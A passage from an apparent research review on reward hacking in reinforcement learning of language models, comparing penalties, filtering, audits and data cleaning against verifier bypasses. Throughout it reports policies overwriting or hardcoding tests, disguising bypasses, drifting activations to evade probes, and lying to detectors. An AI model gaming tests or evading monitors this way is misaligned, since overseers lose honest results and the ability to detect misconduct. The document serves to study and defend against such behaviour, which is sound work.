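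The equation also helps explain why real runs often end up mostly honest or mostly bypassing. In the idealized version of GRPO described earlier, the ratio of honest passes to disguised bypasses stayed fixed, but ordinary gradient steps can change it. In the paper's simplest example, with one answer of each kind, the log-odds change at the rate (1 − p)(P(accepted error) − P(correct)), so the ratio shifts further toward whichever kind of passing answer is already more common. Moya and colleagues caution that this result depends on how the example represents the policy and that not every network will behave the same way.

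### What the verifier's feedback cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues prove three limits on developers' ability to notice a takeover in the training record, even when the record includes every prompt, answer and reward along with the model's parameters and gradients. The record contains no information about correctness beyond the verifier's verdicts.

Such a record can't show whether the verifier accepted any wrong answers. Training produces the same record whether every passing answer is correct or some are wrong, because the verifier gives the same rewards in both cases. Any detector that reads only the record will therefore raise an alarm equally often in both.

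Knowing that accepted errors exist isn't enough to identify them. Suppose we exchange the labels, so that every correct answer becomes an accepted error and vice versa. The record doesn't change, so the detector gives each answer the same verdict as before, and any verdict that was right before the exchange is now wrong.

The same exchange rules out a guarantee that an adjustment will make accepted errors less likely without also making correct answers less likely. An adjustment that does this in one world does the opposite in the other. A KL term has the same limitation, because it restricts how far the policy moves but not in which direction. For example, a KL divergence of 0.02 allows the probability of accepted errors to rise or fall by up to 10 percentage points.

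These worst-case results rule out a method that works for every possible assignment of correct and incorrect labels, but a detector can still succeed on a particular task if it uses outside knowledge. For example, a judge that has learned what a median is can read a submitted program and reject any labeling that counts a wrong median function as correct.

### When telemetry adds information

These limits don't apply to telemetry that carries information about correctness missing from the verifier's verdict, provided developers know how to interpret it. For example, an empty `run_tests()` gets the same verdict as a genuine solution, but counting how many of the original tests ran can tell them apart. If the count is zero, the solution may still be right, but the pass is no evidence that it is.

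Recording the exit code as telemetry adds no information if the verifier already bases its verdict on that code. A test count doesn't help detect special-cased solutions or dummy tests.

Adding a telemetry rule to the reward therefore narrows the problem without removing it. The verifier and the rule together act as a stricter verifier that accepts only unflagged passes, so the bypasses that the rule catches are rejected. The same three limits apply to the remaining passes until developers bring in other evidence.

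### Auditing some of the passing answers

Moya and colleagues propose getting that evidence from audits, which determine whether particular passing answers are correct. For a coding task, an audit could involve rerunning the code on tests the policy has never seen, or having an engineer review it. Each training update then includes a correction that makes the policy less likely to produce the wrong answers that the verifier accepted and the audits caught.

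The plain version of this correction acts as a penalty on those errors. Because the same parameters produce correct answers and accepted errors, it can also make correct answers less likely. The paper's preferred version, projected audit correction, removes the part of the correction that would change the acceptance rate. It has the form

−λ × (the part of ∇P(accepted error) that is perpendicular to ∇p),

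where ∇ denotes the gradient and λ sets the strength. At that point in training, acceptance keeps growing at the rate it would have had anyway. Every passing answer is either correct or an accepted error, so any probability that the correction takes from accepted errors goes to correct answers. Accepted errors become less likely overall only if the correction outweighs the push toward them from the verifier's reward.

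The researchers tested this on Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model. Each prompt gives six digits and a table that replaces each digit with two others, so the correct answer has twelve digits. The verifier checks only the last two digits. Each prompt also contains a hint with the correct last two digits but at least one error before them, so the model can pass by copying the hint. The model first learned from a mixture of correct, copied and failing answers, then trained for 20 rounds with GRPO. The post-training results below are averages over five runs.

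| Training | Answers that pass | Correct answers | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Projected correction, all passing answers audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Projected correction, a random quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| Plain correction, a random quarter audited | 99.5% | 96.1% | 3.4% |

Plain GRPO looked almost perfect when judged by the reward alone. Auditing a random quarter of the passing answers took about 72 audits per run instead of 293 and gave nearly the same correctness as auditing all of them. The projection did not improve the final results, but it helped earlier in training. Correctness after five rounds of full auditing was 85% with the projection and 66% without it. The information from the audits evidently mattered more than the form of the correction.

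This was a favourable test for audits. The labels were always right, and the researchers had built in one obvious shortcut, so even a few audits were likely to find examples of it. An unusual bypass in a large coding environment could be much harder to find.

### Random audits and fixed audits

An audit of a random quarter catches only 25% of the accepted errors, about half the recall of the probe in the puzzle environment. It can still work because every accepted error has the same chance of being audited, and a heavier penalty can make up for a low chance. Moya and colleagues divide the contribution of each error they find by the audit probability, which makes the average correction the same as with full auditing.

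Suppose a pass earns 1. With an audit probability of 25% and a penalty of 4, every version of the bypass earns 1 − 0.25 × 4 = 0 on average. If a fixed rule instead catches every plain bypass but no disguised ones, a disguised bypass still earns 1, whatever the penalty. Audits can't be arbitrarily rare, however, because rarer audits need larger penalties to keep the average at 0, and large penalties make each update noisier.

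Moya and colleagues also analyse audits of a fixed set of answers, where their guarantee requires the set to cover every accepted error that the policy produces during training. With random audits, their estimate of the correction is right on average if every passing answer has a known, nonzero chance of being audited. Neither result applies to errors that no audit can reach.

Auditing a fixed set of errors can still reduce errors outside the set if they have enough in common with the audited ones. This happened in the paper's simulations, where the accepted errors had similar features. Accepted errors became more common without audits, but when the fixed set included enough of them, their total fell below its starting level. Moya and colleagues warn that this benefit may weaken or reverse as the policy changes.

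Sparse access to correct labels has been less effective elsewhere. Egashira and colleagues replaced their faulty verifier with a correct one at regular intervals. Using the correct verifier every tenth step largely rescued runs that would otherwise have levelled off, but the "python" run still collapsed. Preventing that collapse required the correct verifier every second step, and in most cases the policy kept using the trigger even when its answers were right. The correct verifier withheld the undeserved reward but added no penalty, so when it was used every tenth step, the trigger was still rewarded in the other nine.

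Random selection isn't always the best choice either. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a model's own majority vote served as the answer key. Correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose them at random.

### Why the misses of a telemetry rule are repeatable

A telemetry rule resembles a fixed audit set because it always classifies the same record the same way. For example, a rule that flags any episode in which fewer tests ran than the task declares will catch every empty `run_tests()` but no hardcoded solutions. Suppose ten of the first eleven bypasses are empty functions and one is hardcoded. The rule catches 91% of them, the same as a reliable audit that checks each episode with 91% probability. If the policy then switches entirely to hardcoding, the audit still catches 91% of bypasses, but the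 rule catches none.

Adding rules closes some gaps, but it doesn't make the remaining misses random. Rules that rely on test counts will all miss dummy tests. Judges also share blind spots. One study in Gupta and Joshi's review found that nine leading judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones.

Developers could also choose a rule or threshold at random for each episode, but this would help only against bypasses that at least one of the choices can catch. If the minimum runtime varies between 5 and 20 seconds, a policy that always waits 25 seconds passes every time.

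Random audits have the same problem if the audit misses some bypasses. If it reruns the tests from training, solutions that special-case those tests will pass no matter how developers choose the episodes.

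## When has penalizing detected bypass worked?

If a detector catches every version of a bypass, disguising the bypass earns the policy no extra reward, so the penalty only has to make honest work more rewarding than bypassing. The Countdown-Code experiments come closest to this ideal. In other successful cases, the detectors had gaps, but training gave the policy little incentive to find them or few chances to do so.

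### A task where every bypass changes a file

The arithmetic game of Khalifa and colleagues, introduced earlier, is based on Countdown, in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. With the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10 and the target 57, one solution is 83 − 96/6 − 10. The policy returns both the solution file and the test script, so it can also pass by changing the target or rewriting the test.

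The researchers tested penalties on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model most prone to hacking in their study. They first fine-tuned it on about 15,600 worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini, of which about 1.2% contained hacks. Ordinary reinforcement learning turned this small share into a habit, and the final model hacked 96% of the problems. The penalized version of the reward was:

- 1 if the returned test passes and the expression solves the original problem
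- 1 − p if the returned test passes but the expression doesn't solve the original problem
- 0 if the returned test fails

Penalties of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all brought hacking below 20%, with larger penalties working better, and the policy kept improving at the real task. A strict instruction not to tamper with the test suppressed hacking faster, but the policy then stopped solving problems altogether.

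These penalties could work even though a hack still earns more than an honest failure (0.25 with p at 0.75). An honest attempt earns more on average than a hack once the solve rate exceeds 1 − p, which is 75%, 50% or 25% for the three penalties. When the researchers removed the hacks from the fine-tuning examples, the same model learned to solve about 78% of problems, so even the smallest penalty slightly favoured honest work for a policy that had learned the game.

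The formula uses the true reward, which developers usually don't have during training. Khalifa and colleagues argue that a simple file comparison is enough here, because every hack must change either the test or the problem statement. The comparison would be slightly stricter than the formula, since it would also flag an answer that altered the test but solved the original problem.

This completeness depends on the task. The hacks are overt and take a single turn, so the policy can't alter a file, run the test and then restore the file, as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did in Ghosh's experiments. It also can't spread a bypass over many steps that each look harmless.

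### Less hardcoding on other tasks

The penalty also seemed to reduce cheating on tasks outside the model's training. The researchers gave the model programming problems from two collections, HumanEval and LeetCodeDataset, and showed it up to three tests per problem. A judge, GPT-5-nano, estimated the share of passing solutions that cheated, for instance by hardcoding the answers to the visible tests. On HumanEval, this share was 0.38 without a penalty and 0.15 with the largest one. On LeetCodeDataset, it dropped from 0.14 to 0.03.

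This result is good evidence that penalizing one kind of bypass can discourage another. In training, the model had rewritten the test file, but on HumanEval it mostly hardcoded answers, which comparing test files would not detect. The result fits the optimistic view that training against detected misbehaviour also reduces undetected misbehaviour.

However, the original model's share on HumanEval was only 0.03, so the penalized model still cheated five times as often as before any training. The penalty prevented about two thirds of the increase. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because the judge disagreed with human labels on 14% of the unpenalized model's HumanEval answers.

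### Penalties based on imperfect detectors

Few real tasks allow such a complete check. Jiang and colleagues used detectors that can make mistakes, and a strong penalty based on their activation-based detector cut shortcuts from 82% to 3% of passing solutions. Tests that the policy never saw support this result. Under strong penalties, 16 to 17% of all attempts were honest and passed these hidden tests, compared with 3 to 6% without a penalty.

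A moderate penalty also worked, given enough time. At a weight of 1, shortcuts made up 30% of passing solutions over the first 120 steps. In six runs that the researchers continued, the share was 0.0% between steps 260 and 360. With a second detector, shortcuts made up 51% over the same period. That detector adds the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and the answer "Yes" to the policy's work, then reads the activations at that point. The researchers trained both detectors on the same labels, so the difference must come from what each detector reads and how.

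The labels may have helped. Jiang and colleagues labelled an episode as a shortcut whenever the policy attempted one, even if the attempt failed. Most of the detectors they trained only on successful exploits scored failed attempts as less suspicious than honest work on tasks with editable tests. A penalty based on such a detector would do little to discourage failed attempts, which can lead to successful ones. But the study did not compare the two kinds of label in reinforcement learning, so their effect on training is unknown.

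The most encouraging result for telemetry came from a detector that uses no activations. It scores 22 simple features of the final files, of which 15 describe the structure of the code and tests and seven look for values from the visible tests. With this detector in the reward, shortcuts stayed at 1.2% of passing solutions, and the policy had not evaded it after 240 steps. A detector with only the seven value features let through 10.5% within 120 steps. Rewriting comments or renaming variables can fool a detector that counts words, but it doesn't hide that assertions have been removed from a test.

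Two features of the setup made success easier. The prompt told the policy to pass the tests "by any means necessary", which left little incentive to disguise shortcuts at the start. Training also ran for only 120 steps of eight attempts each, or 960 episodes, compared with 102,400 in one of Wong and colleagues' runs, so a rare disguise had about a hundredth as many chances to appear.

### A penalty on internal signs of a shortcut

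Wu and Tang built a detector without any examples of verifier bypass. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences about situations outside programming. In one pair, the first sentence describes closing support tickets without fixing the problem, and the second describes fixing it properly. The average difference between the model's activations on the two kinds of sentence gives a "shortcut direction". An attempt's shortcut score is how far its activations lie along this direction.

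(Wu and Tang describe these as the activations at the end of the prompt. Those would be identical for every attempt at the same puzzle, so they presumably mean the end of the attempt.)

The method standardizes the scores within each group, so z = 1 means one standard deviation above the group's average. For attempts with z above zero, the more successful version changes the reward r to

r′ = r × (1 − α × σ(z)),

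where α sets the strength of the penalty and σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0.5 at z = 0 toward 1. Attempts with z at or below zero keep their full reward. With α at 2, the results were:

| Model | Bypass rate, no penalty | Bypass rate, with penalty | Puzzles solved, no penalty | Puzzles solved, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 99.9% | 24.9% | 1.2% | 12.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.9% | 15.1% | 1.9% | 5.1% |
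| Qwen3-4B | 79.0% | 18.1% | 11.5% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.2% | 16.0% | 14.0% | 24.5% |

The last two columns come from tests that the models could not overwrite, so the improvement is real. A penalty from a Claude Haiku 4.5 judge reduced the bypass rate to 31.6% and 23.6% on the first two models. The shortcut score did somewhat better, but Wu and Tang give no error ranges for these comparisons.

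Phi-4-mini's bypass rate was 84.0% with the penalty strength α at 1 and 24.9% with α at 2. The penalty formula may explain the difference. With α at 1, a bypass with a score one standard deviation above average keeps 0.94 points out of 3.5, which is still more than the 0.5 for code that compiles but fails. With α at 2, every attempt with an above-average score ends up with zero points or less.

Honest solutions with above-average scores lose their reward too. This did surprisingly little harm in an environment without the loophole, where Phi-4-mini solved 15.0% of puzzles with the penalty and 15.2% without it. The false alarms may have been close to random there, which would slow learning without biasing it.

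Raising α beyond 2 didn't reduce bypasses much further, possibly because the scores are relative to the group average. If every attempt in a group is a bypass, those with below-average scores keep their full reward however large α is. Training then favours bypasses that the detector rates as less like shortcuts, which pushes the model toward evading detection.

### More reward for honest work

Both of Wu and Tang's main models turned to the bypass when honest work earned too little reward. To test this, Wu and Tang trained the models without a penalty and limited how many correct attempts could contribute to each update, using limits of 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 out of 256 attempts. The lower the limit, the sooner the models went back to overwriting the tests. On easier puzzles with no limit, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, but Llama-3.2-3B still returned to the bypass.

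Wong and colleagues found that, without a detector, easier puzzles cut the share of runs that ended in hacking from 100% to 60%. They extended those runs from 400 to 800 steps to check whether the easier puzzles had merely delayed the bypass, and the hacking rates hardly changed.

Easier puzzles also lower the accuracy a detector needs. By the earlier calculation, if the model's solve rate is s and the detector is equally accurate on bypasses and honest attempts, its accuracy must exceed 1 − s/2 for honest attempts to earn more reward on average. The untrained model solves 20% of the standard puzzles, which requires accuracy above 90%, and 49% of the easier ones, which requires about 76%.

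Developers can't always use this remedy, because the hard tasks are often the ones they most want the model to learn. Wong and colleagues recommend curriculum learning, which starts with easier tasks and adds harder ones as the solve rate rises. Their experiments used a fixed set of puzzles throughout each run, so they don't show whether the bypass would return when the tasks got harder.

### Better judges for medical advice and biographies

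In their other environments, Wong and colleagues then combined easier tasks with a more capable judge. They also lowered the judge's threshold, so that it caught more hacks but also raised more false alarms.

In medical chat, the reward gave half credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion. The improved penalty reduced such agreement by 23 percentage points compared with training without a detector. This matched the level of a policy trained without the half credit, and medical accuracy didn't fall.

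The biography reward combined scores for detail, correctness and quality, and counted detail twice. Correctness was the share of claims that Wikipedia supported.

| Training | Detail | Correctness | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Equal weights, no detector | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Double weight on detail, no detector | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Double weight, original judge penalty | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
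| Double weight, improved judge penalty | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

The improved penalty eliminated answers that met the researchers' definition of a hack, which was a detail score above 0.70 with correctness below 0.20. The policy was still less accurate than one trained with equal weights. When the researchers undid the changes one at a time, they found that the stronger judge and the lower threshold were critical.

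The improved designs that used probes dropped flagged answers instead of penalizing them, so they provide little evidence about penalties. They do show that recall measured on recorded answers can greatly overstate recall during training. The biography probe caught 68% of hacks in recorded answers, but only about 30% of those that emerged as hacking took hold in training.

### Lie detectors with high recall

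Cundy and Gleave studied lies instead of verifier bypasses, but their experiments show most clearly when a policy becomes honest and when it learns to evade detection. Their dataset has about 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one example, a company's finance chief asks an app's assistant whether anything unusual has happened. The assistant can admit that the app recommended unsuitable content to children, or deny it.

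A probe flags suspected lies, and a careful reviewer checks every flagged answer. A cheaper reviewer, who prefers an undetected lie to the truth, judges the rest. These simulated judgments train a reward model, which then scores the policy's answers during GRPO. After training, 8% of the policy's answers were lies when the probe caught 95% of lies in the dataset, compared with 93% when the probe caught 57%.

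When the researchers allowed one false alarm per 1,000 truthful answers, the probe caught about 68% of lies, and honesty depended on the strong KL term described earlier. When they allowed one per 100, the probe caught about 91%, and the strength of the KL term mattered much less. A KL term can help keep a model honest only if the starting model is honest, so Cundy and Gleave recommend staying close to a trusted reference model.

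In this design, false alarms cost the developer money but don't change the reward, because the careful reviewer corrects them. Cundy and Gleave also tried giving flagged answers a bad score without any review, which would save 48,600 reviews in a typical setup. Policies were still mostly honest at catch rates of 80 to 90%. Above 90%, where false alarms became common, lying increased again in preliminary results. The researchers suggest that penalizing truthful answers gives training extra information about what the detector responds to. A telemetry rule that also flags honest episodes could reveal the same kind of information unless someone reviews the flags.

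The training method also mattered. A policy trained with DPO, which leaves little room for exploration, lied in 15% of its answers when trained with a probe that caught 82% of lies. Developers who train on verifiable tasks can't easily use this approach, because they need the policy to find new solutions through its own attempts.

A detector that catches 90% of bypasses may also be less effective when it acts directly on the reward. Cundy and Gleave trained their policies on a reward model's scores rather than directly on the probe's verdicts, and the reward model had few examples of undetected lies to learn from. Even a reward model trained on the exact rewards recognized only about 35% of undetected lies when the probe's catch rate was 88%. With this more precise model, the probe needed a higher catch rate before the policy became honest. A telemetry rule in the reward is more precise still,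 since every bypass it misses gets the full reward.

### Penalties in production training

There is less public evidence from commercial training. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) used coding environments from the training of Anthropic's Claude models. They gave a model information about reward hacks, then trained it in environments where those hacks worked. The model learned to hack and also began to misbehave in unrelated settings, for instance by sabotaging code and cooperating with malicious users.

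In a run that penalized hacking, misalignment scores did not rise. A penalty that works may therefore also prevent misalignment in other settings, because a policy that never learns to hack has no such habit to carry over. By the same reasoning, this benefit would shrink if the detector missed a hack and the policy learned it.

Developers also describe using detectors to monitor training. *Reward Hacking in Claude Code RL Training* (Liu and Hu, 2026) reviewed 13 of Anthropic's model cards, the reports that accompany new models, and found that the company typically uses its best current model to monitor the training episodes of the next one. *Section 4b*, an outside summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automated system that periodically sampled training transcripts and looked for internal features associated with concepts such as reward hacking and deception.

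Monitoring like this can guide repairs without changing any episode's reward, so it isn't evidence that penalties work. The Qwen Team's coding reward, described earlier, is a clearer example of a developer penalizing what a detector flags. In a statement on cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic says it has renewed its efforts to fix and remove environments that encourage misbehaviour. It adds that improving monitoring and reducing reward hacking get harder as models advance. This is a reason to be cautious about applying results from small models to the largest ones.

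### Does an absence of visible evasion show an absence of evasion?

In the successful cases, researchers measured the policy's behaviour separately from the detector and found that bypasses had fallen, not just the number flagged. Khalifa and colleagues checked the arithmetic, Wu and Tang checked whether a model had rewritten the tests, and Jiang and colleagues used a separate judge and hidden tests.

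However, good behaviour doesn't show that the detector still works. As described earlier, one probe lost almost half its recall during a run in which Qwen3-4B never used the bypass, and only a test on bypasses saved from other runs revealed the loss.

Wu and Tang found that their shortcut direction stayed almost the same during training, but they checked this in runs without a penalty. The check is more informative in penalized runs, because a penalty creates pressure to change the scores. Jiang and colleagues measured detectors during penalized training. Their detector with 22 file features still separated shortcuts from honest work almost perfectly on the policy's own attempts, which is much better evidence that no evasion had occurred.

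The distribution of a detector's scores can reveal evasion in answers that it doesn't flag. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, the policy that lied in 93% of its answers had almost all of them score below the threshold for a flag. Many of the lies still scored well above typical truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them but raised more false alarms. The scores of the policy trained against the 95% detector were similar to those of truthful answers.

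A small audit can also miss rare bypasses. If an audit of 300 randomly chosen episodes finds none, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% at 95% confidence. A 1% rate would mean about 1,000 bypasses in a run of 102,400 episodes, and GRPO can reinforce behaviour much rarer than 1%. The calculation also assumes that the audit detects every bypass in its sample.

Developers can train against a signal by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses an error Anthropic disclosed, which exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the reward function during training. The same error affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. If training may have rewarded reasoning that merely looked clean, a chain of thought with no sign of cheating is weaker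 evidence that the policy didn't cheat.

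## Is it safer to drop flagged episodes than to penalize them?

Dropping flagged episodes damages the detector less than penalizing them does, but it is worse at stopping the bypass. Dropping an episode removes the reward for a detected bypass but doesn't push the policy away from it. Bypasses that the detector misses still earn the full reward, as they do under a penalty.

### What filtering does to the sixteen attempts

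In Wong and colleagues' filtering runs, a flagged episode doesn't count toward its group's mean or standard deviation, and the reward-based part of its loss is zero. The KL term still applies to the episode's text, which keeps that term's strength comparable with unfiltered runs.

In the earlier group of sixteen attempts, the detector flags ten plain bypasses and misses a disguised one. Filtering leaves six attempts, four of which passed. Each pass then has an advantage of √((1/3)/(2/3)), or +0.71.

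| Kind of attempt | Number | No detector | Filtering | Flagged pass scores 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bypass | 10 | +0.38 | No update | −0.58 |
| Disguised bypass | 1 | +0.38 | +0.71 | +1.73 |
| Honest pass | 3 | +0.38 | +0.71 | +1.73 |
| Honest failure | 2 | −2.65 | −1.41 | −0.58 |
| Sum for attempts that define `run_tests()` | 11 | +4.16 | +0.71 | −4.04 |

Filtering nearly doubles the push toward the disguised bypass, while the penalty makes it 4.6 times as strong. But the penalty does better in the last row, where its net effect is to discourage the policy from beginning an overwrite. Filtering still encourages this slightly because the only overwrite left in the update passed, which gives overwriting a 100% success rate, compared with 60% for honest attempts.

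When rewards are pass/fail, a bypass that gets through any filter earns the highest possible reward, so its advantage is never negative. A more accurate detector slows the spread of bypasses by letting fewer through, but only a penalty can make successful bypasses count against the behavior. Failed attempts also count against it, provided that they stay in the update.

The smaller advantage may not help if the training program averages over only the remaining episodes. If every group shrank from sixteen attempts to six, the missed bypass would contribute 0.71/6, or 0.118, to its group's average, compared with 1.73/16, or 0.108, under the penalty. *Steering RL Training* describes a failure of this kind, called over-screening. In one run, a probe-based filter eventually dropped more than half of the episodes, and the few bypasses it missed had a large influence on the small batches that remained.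 A working penalty keeps batches full by making flagged episodes rarer, which a filter does not do directly.

Filtering can also leave a group with no gradient, because the advantages are all zero when the remaining attempts have the same reward. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls this a zero-variance prompt. Suppose the detector caught all eleven bypasses and all five honest attempts passed. Penalizing the bypasses would give each honest pass an advantage of +1.48, which favours honest work over the bypass. Dropping them would leave five identical rewards, so the policy would learn nothing from a puzzle it can solve honestly.

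Filtering handles false alarms better than penalizing does. If the detector wrongly flags one of the three honest passes, a penalty gives that correct solution an advantage of −0.48, while a filter just drops it. In *Steering RL Training*, policies trained with filtering scored about 2.3 points higher on coding than policies trained with penalties from equally accurate detectors.

### Filtering with probes and judges

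When Wong and colleagues penalized attempts flagged by a probe, the policy's activations drifted until the same text got a lower probe score. Filtering out flagged attempts completely prevented this drift, probably because a penalty gives flagged attempts a lower reward than unflagged ones in the same group, so the update favours whatever lowers the probe's score, while a filter removes flagged attempts from that comparison.

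The policies still learned to bypass the verifier in ways the probe had missed from the start. With judges, filtering brought no benefit. A judge reads only the text, so there was no activation drift for filtering to prevent, and the bypasses the judge missed earned as much reward as before.

The earlier experiments in *Steering RL Training* also favour penalties over filtering for stopping the bypass. Across all the detectors, hacking rose above 20% in four filtered runs but only one penalized run. With a probe, one of three filtered runs ended in hacking, compared with none of the three penalized runs. With a judge, two of three filtered runs ended in hacking. There were few runs, but the results fit the arithmetic above.

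Wong and colleagues recommend dropping flagged episodes specifically when the detector is a probe. This makes sense for developers who also want to use the probe to inspect the finished model, since a probe is of little use for inspection if the policy has learned to evade it. When the detector is a judge, developers don't have this reason to accept the higher risk of bypass that comes with filtering.

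A filter can fail even if its detector misses only one kind of hack. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, trained a very small model, SmolLM2-135M, in six toy environments. In one, the model answers simple questions and gets an extra 0.1 reward for each use of "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed" when the question is about colour. The detector flags the first three words but never "indeed". Across the six environments, models trained with either penalties or filtering hacked almost exclusively in ways the detector missed.

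A bonus of 0.1 for using the word "indeed" is enough to reinforce it because GRPO rescales rewards within each group. If eight correct answers remain after filtering and one of them contains "indeed", that answer scores 1.1 against 1.0 for the others and gets an advantage of +2.65. Ward and colleagues chose environments where penalties lead to undetected hacks, so their results don't show how often this happens in practice.

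### Why perfect labels were not enough

Wong and colleagues also filtered with the true labels, which removed every completed bypass from the update, but hacking still broke out in four of ten runs. In the earlier experiments, which used three shorter runs, it reached only 0.9%.

The problem is that the labels count an episode as a hack only if the answer overwrites `run_tests()`, passes its own version and fails the original tests. Overwrites therefore stayed in the update if the solution failed even the replacement tests or was correct anyway. In a run that the researchers examined, these two kinds of overwrite came to make up most of the remaining episodes. They think this happened because, without a penalty, the policy doesn't learn that the overwrite is the bad behaviour.

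A small calculation suggests a second reason. Suppose a policy overwrites the tests with an empty function in eight of sixteen attempts, and a quarter of its solutions are correct whether or not it overwrites them.

| Kind of attempt | Correct | Wrong | Remaining after a perfect filter | Success rate in the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrites the tests | 2 | 6 | 2 correct | 100% |
| Honest | 2 | 6 | 2 correct, 6 wrong | 25% |

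The filter drops wrong solutions only from the overwriting row, so overwriting looks far more successful than honest work even though it did nothing to improve the solutions. The two remaining overwrites have a total advantage of +2.45, and the eight honest attempts have a total of −2.45. If a penalty instead scores the six wrong overwrites as failures, both rows have the same success rate and both totals are zero.

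This bias is weaker when the replacement tests do some real checking. Wrong solutions can then fail those tests, and the failures stay in the update and discourage overwriting.

Whether a filter removes the bias therefore depends on the evidence it uses. A filter that replays solutions against the original tests would have the same bias, because it would keep correct overwrites and drop wrong ones. A filter that counts how many original tests ran would get zero for every overwrite and drop them all. The correct overwrites would count as false alarms under the true labels, but dropping them is what removes the bias.

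### Flagging more episodes

The remedy that Wong and colleagues adopted is to pair filtering with a more sensitive detector, so that it also drops many of the attempted hacks. The cost is a larger number of honest episodes lost. A simple formula shows what this buys:

odds of a bypass after filtering = odds before × (1 − recall) / (1 − false-positive rate).

The table applies it to the probes from the three environments, using error rates measured on recorded answers.

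| Probe | Hacks dropped | Honest answers dropped | Odds of a hack multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, standard threshold | 51% | 10% | 0.54 |
| Coding, lowest threshold | 88% | 40% | 0.20 |
| Medical chat, original threshold | 18% | 10% | 0.92 |
| Medical chat, lower threshold | 75% | 48% | 0.48 |
| Biography, original threshold | 62% | 27% | 0.52 |
| Biography, lower threshold | 68% | 32% | 0.47 |

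In medical chat, the researchers lowered the threshold, dropped flagged episodes instead of penalizing them, and used easier questions. All three changes helped reduce agreement with patients' wrong suggestions, which fell by 22 percentage points compared with training without a detector. Medical accuracy fell by only about one point.

That is a good result for a filter that drops nearly half of the honest answers, but medical chat was a favourable case. Agreement earned only half credit, so correct answers still earned more than any hacks the probe missed. In the coding environment, a missed bypass earns no less than a correct solution.

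Results were worse in the biography environment, where hacking fell by only 9 points and the ablations suggest that filtering and the easier prompts slightly hurt. If the probe's false-positive rate stayed at 32% after its recall dropped to about 30%, the filter was removing hacked and honest biographies at about the same rate, which is no better than dropping answers at random.

A sensitive filter also increases the compute needed for training. With a false-positive rate of 48%, it drops about eight of every sixteen honest answers, so developers would have to generate roughly twice as many to keep the batch the same size. Extra episodes don't help if the false alarms follow a pattern. For example, a telemetry rule that drops every episode with a short test run would also drop honest solutions to tasks whose tests are quick, so the policy would learn little from those tasks.

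### Cleaning the data before reinforcement learning

Developers can also filter out bypasses before reinforcement learning starts. They often first fine-tune the model on worked examples from a stronger one, and some of those examples may contain bypasses. The Countdown-Code experiments by Khalifa and colleagues show that even a few such examples can matter a lot.

Hacks made up 1.2% of the o4-mini examples, fewer than 200, and were included by accident. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes rewrote the test when it couldn't find a solution. The researchers followed common practice and kept every solution that passed the test as o4-mini returned it, which removed honest failures but kept successful hacks.

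Without this fine-tuning, only two of eight models learned to hack during reinforcement learning. After it, several of the other six began to hack within 100 steps, although their hacking rates had started near zero. Hacking rates for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80 to 90% during training, while Llama-3.1-8B never learned to hack.

The examples also seem to have taught a particular way to cheat. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was given them, cheated almost entirely by rewriting the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone, changed the target number instead.

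To check that the share of hacks was responsible, the researchers built datasets of exactly 2,000 examples with 5%, 10% or 20% hacks and used them on three smaller models. Hacking started latest with the 5% dataset in all three models. In Llama-3.2-3B, it eventually reached about 80% with every dataset, so a cleaner dataset only delayed it. In Qwen2.5-3B, it levelled off at about 19% with the 5% dataset, compared with roughly 45 to 52% for the other two.

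Removing all the hacks worked much better. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the cleaned examples and then ran the same reinforcement learning, hacking stayed near zero throughout. The true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any approach they tried, including penalties. The bypass still earned the full reward, but the policy hardly ever produced it, so training had almost no bypasses to reinforce.

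Khalifa and colleagues recommend cleaning the data when it is practical to verify it once, and using penalties otherwise. Cleaning requires a reliable check of every example, which is easy for arithmetic and much harder for large software projects. It also doesn't protect against bypasses that a model finds without any examples, as Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct did.

An imperfect filter may leave enough hacks in the training data to teach the model to hack. A detector that catches 90% of the hacks in the Countdown-Code examples would reduce their share from 1.2% to about 0.12%. Countdown-Code didn't test whether that smaller share would still be enough.

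With low recall, filtering barely changes the data. Ward and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on records of other models' coding work, half of which contained hacks. Dropping a random fifth of the hacks lowered their share only from 50% to 44%. The resulting model hacked more often on new tasks than one trained on perfectly filtered data, which did so on fewer than about 5% of them. Even perfect filtering didn't remove the ability to hack. When a prompt told that model to look for exploits, it hacked on roughly 30% of tasks, about as often as before training. (These results come from one run per method and 99 test tasks.)

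### Why repeated filtering selects for what the detector misses

Filtering a fixed dataset doesn't add new bypasses to it. If the dataset contains ten plain bypasses and one disguised one, and the detector catches only the plain ones, the disguised one remains and the model may learn from it.

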